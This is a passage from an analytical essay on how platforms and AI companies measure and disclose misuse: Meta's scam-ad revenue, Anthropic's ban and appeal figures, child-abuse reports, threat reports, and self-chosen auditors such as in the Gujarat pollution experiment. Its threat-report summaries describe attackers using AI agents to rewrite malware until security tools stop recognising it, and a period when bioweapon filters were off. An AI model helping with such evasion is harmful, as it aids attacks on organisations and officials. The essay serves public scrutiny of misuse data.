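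In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in one month. More than three quarters of the money came through agencies whose ads Meta keeps running until a person has checked them, even if its software has flagged them. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no, because “the revenue impact is too high”. The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and first wanted to check that the colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object. It expected even this money to come back through other accounts. Stone said these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

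### Meta's reply and the fall in user reports

Meta responded that the documents “present a selective view that distorts Meta’s approach to fraud and scams”. Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate “rough and overly-inclusive”. He said Meta had later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate had included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the new figure. He said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and had then spent the money. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent worldwide over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Meta fought fraud aggressively, he said, because users and honest advertisers did not want it.

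The objection to the 10.1 percent is plausible, since a rough detector can flag harmless ads. If a third of the flagged revenue was legitimate, the total would fall from $16 billion to about $11 billion. But Meta's managers trusted the estimate enough to base targets on it, aiming for 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent a year later and 5.8 percent in 2027. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta said only that fraud made up less than 10 percent of revenue. A customer in Grossman's model would assume the true share is just under 10 percent, because a company with a much lower figure would publish it. Meanwhile, outsiders' estimates may be far too high. Press.pl's *Fundacja Instrat* reports that a Polish foundation put scam ads at 37 percent of Meta's revenue in Poland, which Meta called “fiction”.

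The 58 percent fall in reports is Meta's best evidence that it reduced the harm. The number of reports, however, depends on two things:

reports = scam ads seen × share of them that users report

Suppose users see 10 billion scam ads in a month and report one in 10,000, for a total of one million reports. Reports would fall by 58 percent if users saw only 4.2 billion scam ads and reported them at the same rate, or if they still saw 10 billion but reported only about one in 24,000.

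Users had reasons not to report scam ads. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about fraudsters' messages. Those reports were about messages rather than ads, but users who got no answer may have stopped reporting both. The European Commission also provisionally found that Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting scam ads. These problems could explain a fall in reports over the 18 months only if they got worse during that time. Reports could also fall if the ads became harder to recognise, as might happen when scammers use AI to imitate public figures.

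Growth in advertising, on the other hand, would mean that reports fell more per ad view than in total. In April 2026, Meta reported a 19 percent yearly rise in ad views, according to the Santa Clara complaint. If views had grown at that rate during the 18 months, reports per ad view would have fallen by 65 percent. The fall in reports probably reflects some real improvement, but it is about twice as large as the reduction Meta planned. Meta's target was a 28 percent cut, from 10.1 to 7.3 percent of revenue, though that target also covers gambling and banned goods.

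Meta could settle much of this by having reviewers label a random sample of the ads it shows each quarter, as it already does for posts. Platformer notes that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams. The Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of the US Congress, asked Meta for its response rate to user complaints about fraud in each year since 2020. That would show whether people had more or less reason to complain.

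The number of removed ads, an enforcement count, is even harder to interpret. Meta said in a statement quoted by LegalReader that it removed more than 159 million in all of 2025. An ad that Meta blocked before anyone saw it counts the same as one it removed after a million people saw it. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, which could mean that it was more diligent than Meta or that scammers submitted more ads to it.

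### The Match and Rhode Island lawsuits

The dating site Match.com allegedly earned money from scammers without charging them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued its owner, Match Group, in September 2019. Free members could learn that someone had written to them, but had to subscribe to read the message. According to the complaint, Match sent free members ads about messages from accounts it had already flagged as likely frauds. When flagged accounts wrote to paying subscribers, Match held the messages until it had finished its checks. If the FTC was right, a failure to detect fraud can't explain why free members got less protection, because Match had already flagged the accounts whose messages it used to sell subscriptions.

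The FTC also alleged that, by Match's own analysis, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving such an ad between June 2016 and May 2018. Some of them would have subscribed anyway, so the number is an upper limit on the sales these ads produced within a day. Match denied wrongdoing and said that it caught most improper accounts within hours. In March 2022, a federal judge dismissed both counts about the fraudulent messages. The judge relied on Section 230, a law that shields online services from liability for what their users write, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Match paid $14 million in August 2025 to settle the other counts, which concerned a subscription guarantee, billing disputes and cancellations.

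That ruling may explain why Rhode Island's suit against Meta stresses that the company helped to make the ads. Rhode Island filed the suit on 22 October 2026 and was the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office accuses Meta of continuing to run the ads for the revenue while telling the public that it worked hard to prevent them. The office also alleges that Meta helped scammers with design and used its data on users to help them find vulnerable people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that one ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. Horwitz and Paul report that Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said that the attorney general had refused to discuss its work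 against scams.

The suit adds little evidence about the scale of the problem because its main figures come from Reuters. The attorney general's statement presents the 10 percent as a fact that Meta knew, although it was a projection that Meta disputes. A trial could force Meta to produce the corrected figure. The state wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. Taking the profits would remove much of the gain from leaving scam ads up, and a monitor would make the ads harder to hide. But the state can cite 15 billion scam ads a day only because Meta's staff counted them, so other companies may decide it is safer not to count their own.

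## What AI companies publish about misuse

In October 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of its revenue from customers who broke its rules, a kind of estimate Meta had made but had not published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which drew on Anthropic's share-sale filing, reports that these customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts total revenue for those months at $33.2 billion, so these customers paid Anthropic about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

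Anthropic's estimate is not quite a misuse rate, because it counts breaches of the company's commercial terms as well as its usage policy. The group could include a firm that resold access without permission as well as a gang that wrote ransomware. The estimate covers only customers that Anthropic had identified, and the company warned that it might change as monitoring improved. Still, the sum is large enough to matter to the business, while the income from Grok's images of undressed people hardly was.

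Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting such customers in August and September, near the end of the nine months. It expects their share of revenue to fall and told investors that this could slow its growth. Banning a customer may cost Anthropic less than the lost revenue, because it buys expensive short-term computing capacity when demand exceeds its supply, and a ban can reduce how much it needs. Similarly, when Instagram bans a scam ad, another advertiser can take the slot.

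A company that is about to sell shares can't safely hide a known threat to its growth, so the disclosure was only partly voluntary. It is still evidence against the prediction that AI companies will avoid looking for misuse that brings in money. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published such an estimate among its regular safety figures, which are all counts.

### Bans and appeals

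On its Transparency Hub page, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans. The earliest count, published in February 2025, covers the second half of 2024. The latest covers the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| First half of 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
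| Second half of 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| First half of 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In August 2025, Anthropic still listed breaking its Usage Policy as the only reason for a ban. In January 2026, it added breaking its terms of service or its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include both scammers and a programmer who may harm nobody but uses Claude from China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The count of 1.45 million for late 2025 already used the wider wording, so that wording can explain the jump in 2026 only if Anthropic then enforced the added rules much more strictly.

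Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next, and the published numbers allow several explanations.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Effect on misuse per user |
|---|---|---|
| More customers | Revenue grew several times over | None |
| Harder enforcement against unsupported regions | Anthropic now lists this ground | None |
| Banned users returning with new accounts | Anthropic warned investors about this | None, since one person counts several times |
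| Rivals opening accounts in bulk to copy Claude | Anthropic has described such cases | A rise, though a few organisations could cause it |
| Better detection | Anthropic says it keeps improving its safeguards | None |
| A lower enforcement threshold | A larger share of appeals succeeded | None, but more wrongful bans |
| More people misusing Claude | Anthropic has described new kinds of attack | A rise |

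Anthropic's growth probably explains a good part of the increase in bans. The company took in about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue for the second half of 2025 was probably between $2.8 billion and $6.1 billion, assuming that fourth-quarter revenue was between that of the third quarter and that of the first quarter of 2026. So revenue grew roughly three- to sixfold, while bans grew eightfold. If accounts had grown as fast as revenue, bans per account would have risen by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But much of the new revenue likely came from businesses that each spent more, so accounts probably grew more slowly than revenue and bans per account probably rose by more.

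Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing its total number of accounts. The accounts it banned would be 23 percent of the total if customers used 50 million accounts during the half-year, but only 2.3 percent if they used 500 million. It could also separate paid accounts from free ones in its figures. Without that split, outsiders can't test whether it demands more proof before banning a paying customer.

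The appeals suggest that a lower threshold was partly responsible. About one appeal in ten succeeded in the first half of 2026, compared with one in thirty in the previous half-year. If a company starts banning people on weaker suspicion, it will ban more innocent people, and a larger share of appeals will succeed. But the success rate would also rise if Anthropic had begun to review appeals more carefully.

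Many Chinese users saw the figures as proof of mass wrongful bans. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), from the technology outlet 新智元, called them outrageous and concluded that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than let one offender through. The article took the many failed appeals as a sign that appealing is pointless, but they could equally mean that most of the bans were right. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. The real number is probably well below that, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal every ban.

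Later counts will cover a different set of offences because Anthropic's new rules took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the rules forbid networks of fake websites meant to sway search engines and AI answers. They also drop a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. 新智元 adds that Anthropic has forbidden cruelty toward Claude, so some bans could involve no human victim. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also lets it slow down, limit or suspend users it only suspects of breaking the rules, and a count of bans can leave out much of this milder enforcement.

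### Reports of child sexual abuse material

OpenAI sent 947 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI explains that one user or image can lead to several reports, and that it also counts the follow-up reports it sends in especially serious cases, so these figures are not the number of offenders.

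As with user reports of Meta's scam ads, the number of reports depends on how much material there is and how much of it someone spots. Suppose users upload 10,000 illegal images in one half-year and the company finds 5 percent of them. At one report per image, it files 500 reports. In the next half-year, users upload only 8,000 images, but a new detector finds 60 percent of them, so the company files 4,800 reports. Reports have risen almost tenfold even though uploads have fallen by a fifth.

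Something like this probably happened at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, when its reports rose 79-fold but its number of users did not. New features that let people upload images may have added to the problem, but OpenAI must also have begun to find or report a much larger share of the material. If so, the low figure for early 2024 left out most of it. Growth in use alone could explain the later rise of about 70 percent, from 75,027 to 126,597.

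US law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find but doesn't require them to search for it. A company that doesn't search can therefore legally report almost nothing and appear safer than one that searches every upload.

Anthropic's figures are much smaller, and the company changed both its unit of counting and its detection method over time. Hash matching, the older method, compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images. Classifiers can also recognise abuse images that nobody has catalogued.

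| | Anthropic's total | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 421 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| First half of 2025 | 613 | Pieces of content | Hash matching |
| Second half of 2025 | 5,005 | Pieces of content | Hash matching and classifiers |
| First half of 2026 | 15,079 | Reports | Hash matching and classifiers |

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic attributes 12,614 reports to hash matching and 2,018 to a classifier for new material. Another 193 concern grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the published total. The difference may come from a category that Anthropic didn't list.

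New classifiers can't explain most of the latest rise. In early 2026, hash matching alone produced two and a half times as many reports as the pieces of content Anthropic had reported by all methods in the previous half-year. One report can contain several images, so the increase could be even larger if counted in pieces of content. More users, or a search that covered more of Anthropic's products, would fit the numbers better. Anthropic searches only what it calls first-party services, while its Usage Policy also covers people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers.

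AI companies have less reason to overlook abuse images than almost any other crime, because the images earn them little and expose them to criminal law. A company that searches hard for these images may still be slow to look for scammers who pay by the token. The number of reports a company files also doesn't measure their quality, and most of xAI's reports were unusable.

### How a case gets into a threat report

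Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports, which describe individual groups that misused their models and how the company stopped them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven subjects include biological misuse, surveillance, fraud and distillation, in which a rival copies a model. Anthropic warns that “the cases we share here aren’t typical misuse” and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. The Associated Press repeated the warning in a story carried by WDBO, an American radio station.

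To appear in such a report, a misuser has to attract the company's attention, leave enough evidence for investigators and do something new or striking. This excludes skilled attackers whom nobody notices, and people who write thirty ordinary scam messages a day, even if 100,000 others do the same. A reader who sees ten cases of espionage and two of fraud can therefore infer almost nothing about which is more common.

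The cases can still show what people are able to do. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude in every stage of its work. When security software recognised one of its tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the software no longer recognised it. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect the devices of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account, so at least part of the account has outside support.

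In another case, criminals stole a business customer's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This suggests that victims who can see the charges on their bill don't always check them quickly.

The only misuse Anthropic found of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, was one case of distillation. It credits the safeguards on Mythos with greatly reducing harmful hacking. That may be right, but attackers may also have had less access to these models or hidden their misuse better. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. Anthropic loses money from copying but usually earns money from scammers' use of its models. A few selected cases cannot show whether it searches as hard for scams as for copying.

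OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia and used a chatbot as its receptionist. People then took over and used ChatGPT to translate messages pressing the men for money. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim.

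OpenAI first says this operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its later section on impact is more cautious. That section relies mainly on the scammers' own messages, which suggest that they may have been in touch with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI says it couldn't verify this. The more cautious version is better to use because scammers who report to a boss have a motive to exaggerate.

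### The 832 banned hackers

The difference between a set of cases and a rate matters especially for *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study that Anthropic published in June 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 recorded actions. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 percent) had used AI to write malware.

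The 67% figure refers to 560 of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the 832 “just a subset” of the banned accounts, chosen because the company had enough detail about them, so the figure isn't the share of all banned hackers who wrote malware. Calling it “67% of banned accounts” would also be badly wrong, because Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and 560 is about 0.04 percent of that number.

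Studying only the banned accounts that investigators have enough detail on can change the result a great deal. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic banned 10,000 accounts for hacking, and 2,000 of their users wrote malware. Writing malware takes long technical conversations, so investigators might have enough detail on 28 percent of those users, or 560. The other 8,000 might have asked only a few questions about phishing or stolen passwords, leaving enough detail on 3.4 percent, or 272. Malware writers would then make up 67 percent of the 832 accounts in the sample, but only 20 percent of all the banned accounts. The bias could run the other way if malware writers were better at hiding what they did.

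Some coverage kept the distinction. *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, from Help Net Security, quoted Anthropic's warning about the subset. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reported the percentage and stated that it was based on 832 accounts.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. They accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The selection of accounts may also have contributed, because investigators who learned to document break-ins more fully would have had enough detail to include more of them.

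The score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model helped, and the actual or possible impact, so a higher score also doesn't mean that more people suffered harm. Guru and colleagues added these instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly when one was missing, for example when they knew of no victim. They describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed.

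In its shorter summary, Anthropic stresses that attackers are moving toward the later, harder stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues call the shift in techniques “subtle”. They found that attackers used models mainly in the early stages throughout the year, and that moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network made up only 0.7 percent of recorded actions. They also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. Their sample can't establish this, though it may well be true, because the sample was chosen for its detail.

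Verizon, the US telecoms company, included some of these results in its 2026 report on data breaches, which security teams consult when they decide what to defend against. Anthropic is also discussing changes to the ATT&CK catalogue with MITRE, the organisation that maintains it. The sample suits that purpose, because a catalogue of techniques needs good examples, however common each one is. The 67 percent would be a much weaker basis for dividing a company's security budget, which depends on how common each technique is.

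### What other companies publish

The largest developers publish such different things that nobody can rank them by misuse.

| | Main published information | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans, appeals, CyberTipline reports, threat reports and one estimate of revenue from rule-breakers | How many accounts it has, and how many of those it banned were paid |
| OpenAI | CyberTipline reports, threat reports and estimates of users in distress, such as the 0.15 percent with signs of suicidal planning | How many people are behind the CyberTipline reports |
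| Google | Threat reports on its Gemini models, and CyberTipline reports for the whole company | How many of those CyberTipline reports concern Gemini |
| Meta | Prevalence of rule-breaking posts on Facebook and Instagram | Misuse of its chatbot that never appears in a post |
| xAI | X's yearly risk reports to the European Union | Grok, which the first three reports don't mention |
| Developers of open-weight models | Mostly tests they run before release | What people do with copies on their own computers |

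Developers of open-weight models can count misuse on services they operate, but not on the machines of people who download the models and run them privately. OpenAI encountered this problem when investigating a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway and that the wider operation used locally installed models, especially Chinese ones. When a company bans such a user, misuse of its own service falls, but total misuse may not.

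European law requires online services to fill in a common form about how they moderate content, but the results can still be hard to compare. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the law covers only some features of Claude.ai and that the form doesn't always suit such a service. A low number on the form could therefore mean that most of the misuse happened in features the form doesn't cover.

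### Whether the figures are too low or too high

The revenue estimate is the best evidence that Anthropic's counts miss much of the misuse. In the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, yet customers who broke its rules still provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue over nine months. A company that removed worthless fake accounts quickly and paying offenders slowly would produce this pattern. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, because a program that opens thousands of accounts is easier to recognise than a business that mixes forbidden work with ordinary work. Anthropic could show which explanation is right by publishing how long each kind of account stayed open after the first warning sign.

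Critics more often suspect companies of exaggerating misuse. After the threat report of September 2026, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic “says more stuff that cannot be verified” and that the media repeat it without asking questions. A company that catches Russian spies using its model looks vigilant, and the model looks powerful. An alarming result can be good for business, as it was for White Ops, which sold protection against the bots it counted. Anthropic ends its summary of the 832 accounts by promising to give its most powerful tools to defenders first.

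This suspicion applies more to the broad claims about trends than to the individual cases. Some of the cases also appear in outside sources. Microsoft has described the hotel attacks, and the FBI has publicly warned about a scam in OpenAI's report, in which fake law firms offered to recover victims' money. OpenAI also plays down its own product's role. It found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. The reports also carry a legal risk for the companies, because victims could use them as evidence.

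Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about misuse looks sincere but incomplete. Anthropic kept publishing its appeals figures after the share of overturned bans had more than tripled, when a company that cared only about its image would have been tempted to stop. It also disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards, although doing so advertised neither its diligence nor the power of its model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

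Even when companies report sincerely, they leave out information, and the most important gap concerns misuse that earns them revenue. Anthropic has published one estimate of this misuse. Outsiders can't yet repeat the estimate, though embedded assessors (outside evaluators with staff-like access) might be able to. xAI deserves less benefit of the doubt because X's European reports gave no warning of what happened in January 2026.

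## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

An outside auditor could check a company's misuse figures, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a client by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters through an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment compared auditors' reports with a second party's measurements at the same plants.

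### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by ordering yearly outside audits of highly polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the experiment. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

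The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

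The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who re-checked | Nobody, as far as auditors knew | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
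| Reward for accuracy | None | From 2010, higher pay for more accurate auditors |

The colleges repeated the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, testing for the same pollutants at the same places. In 2010 the researchers began scoring each auditor by how far its readings differed from these *back-checks*, adjusting for how much each pollutant normally varies. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

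Toward the end of 2010 the researchers also sent the colleges to back-check a sample of ordinary plants, without telling the auditors. The auditors' readings differed especially widely from the back-checks for particles in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73 percent of the auditors' readings were just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, compared with 59 percent in the back-checks.

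The back-check readings didn't bunch just under the limit as the auditors' did, so the bunching wasn't an innocent result of plants aiming for that level. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who doesn't want to pay for measurements can apparently write down a number slightly below the limit, whether the plant is clean or dirty.

The next table covers all the pollutants, using percentages worked out from the researchers' estimates.

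| Share of readings within the limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. At the reformed plants, 39 percent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

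About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than ordinary plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network that ran the study, gives the reduction as 28 percent. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

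Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have changed plants' behavior only where the regulator was likely to punish the plant.

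### Which changes mattered and which survived

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy, because every plant audited under the reformed system got all four. The 473 plants in the experiment were too few to test each change separately. The 80 percent figure comes from the last audits of 2010, when pay for accuracy was already in force, so it doesn't show what the other three changes would have achieved without it.

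Two observations from outside the randomised comparison suggest that checking auditors' accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. When the colleges started to back-check ordinary plants, auditors who had just been back-checked became more accurate at those plants.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take higher pay without doing a better job. Back-checks do less good if plants still hire the auditors, because a reputation for leniency still helps auditors get work. Random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

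Gujarat kept the parts of the reform that software could run. The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Since then a computer system has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed price. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces an order showing that random assignment was still in use in 2020. But 3ie found in 2019 that the regulator had never introduced the on-site back-checks, and its officials read through the audit reports instead.

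India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 of these reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, found that the auditors' air readings did not match the regulator's inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. It also found that the public couldn't see the reports. The mismatches don't prove that false reporting had returned, since pollution varies from day to day and most of these plants were large, unlike those in the experiment. Back-checks soon after each audit would have helped show whether it had.

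In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued nationwide audit rules. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random but also list audits that a project's owner assigns, and it isn't clear how the two fit together. They leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't deal with conflicts of interest caused by how auditors are paid. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. The shortage is a reason to use outside auditors, but it also leaves few officials to re-check their work.

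### When the customer hires the checker

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor. Online advertising comes close to being an exception, because advertisers hire firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to look for bots in the traffic that others sell them. These firms can advise against bidding when a visitor looks like a bot (pre-bid filtering). They can also recognise a bot after the ad has appeared and remove the view from the advertiser's bill. However, they also sell services to websites, so they aren't entirely on the advertisers' side.

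In March 2025 a competitor, Adalytics, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, in effect a back-check of these firms. Adalytics used records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes, such as archiving pages, so it knew that every recorded visit came from a bot. The paper reports that ads from thousands of brands were shown to these bots over at least five years. Some of the ads, including the US Navy's, contained code that referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service.

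Adalytics also looked at a tool that IAS provides to websites. The tool labelled bots as human in 17 percent of visits where the bots openly identified themselves as bots, and in 77 percent of visits where they did not. The sample included only three bots, which can't represent all bots, and Adalytics warned readers not to draw conclusions about the size of the problem.

The main dispute is whether anyone paid for these ads. Adalytics wrote that invoices and logs from some of its clients suggested they had, but outsiders can't see those documents. DoubleVerify (2025) replied that it removes such views before billing, and that they amount to less than 0.3 percent of the ads it handles. It added that more than 90 percent of Adalytics' examples involved URLScan, a bot that does not identify itself, although Adalytics had presented its study as one of bots that do.

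DoubleVerify also reviewed 115 examples from the study. It found no sign of its own involvement in 62 of them and concluded that it had caught every "eligible" view, meaning every view for which it still had full data. Only DoubleVerify can confirm this, because only it has the records. Adalytics is open to a similar objection because it did not name the company behind one of its three bots. IAS reaffirmed its “multi-tiered approach to combating ad fraud”, according to MediaPost's *He Said, She Said, Bot Said*.

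AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* asked more than a dozen people in the industry about the findings. They suggested that the verification firms might not receive the data in which a bot identifies itself, might use outdated lists of addresses or might check only a sample of traffic. A former IAS employee claimed to have seen the company run bot detection on only half of the traffic. A bot-detection specialist thought that neither sampling nor deliberately letting some bots through could explain misses over three years, and called them a detection failure. One advertising executive pays the firms for every ad and so had assumed that they check everything.

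DoubleVerify sued Adalytics, and in April 2026 federal judge Theodore Chuang let most of the case go ahead, including claims of defamation and false advertising. The ruling does not decide who is right, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*). Tushnet (2026) notes in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* that DoubleVerify did not dispute the literal truth of most of the statements it sued over, but objected to the implication that its customers regularly pay for bots.

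Adalytics has convincing evidence that filters applied before the bid let known bots through, and DoubleVerify's own claim to stop 99 percent of simple bots at that stage implies that some get through. The evidence on how much money advertisers lost is much weaker. Measuring the loss would require someone independent to match the bots' visits with the verification firms' records and the advertisers' bills. A rival has a motive to find fault, and the lawsuit may discourage others from trying.

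### What accreditation covers

The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US industry body whose members include broadcasters, advertisers and ad agencies, is supposed to check the services that measure audiences or detect bots. It accredits a service after an accounting firm has audited it, and the service pays for the audit. When auditing bot detection, the firms apply the MRC's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020).

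According to DoubleVerify, this standard requires firms to filter out bots after an ad has run and treats filtering before the bid as optional. MediaPost's *MRC Rebuts Sensational 'Fraud' Report* reports that the Media Rating Council (MRC) criticised Adalytics for looking only at filtering before the bid. The council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that it avoids the word "fraud" because the word implies intent, which cannot always be established. The MRC and Adalytics could both be right, because a firm can meet the standard even if the pre-bid filter its customers pay for misses many bots.

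The Media Rating Council (MRC) accredits particular products and figures, not whole companies. Its *MRC Accreditation Status Quarterly Update* (2026) lists a new accreditation in June 2026 for an IAS service that helps advertisers avoid bots before they bid, 15 months after Adalytics' study. Google's *Media Rating Council (MRC) accredited metrics* tells advertisers that the MRC has not accredited Google's filtering of sophisticated bots for clicks and some other figures. A less scrupulous company could advertise its accreditation and let customers assume that it covers the figure they care about. An AI company could likewise have an auditor confirm only how many accounts it banned, then call its whole misuse report audited.

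### Newspapers and the auditors they deceived

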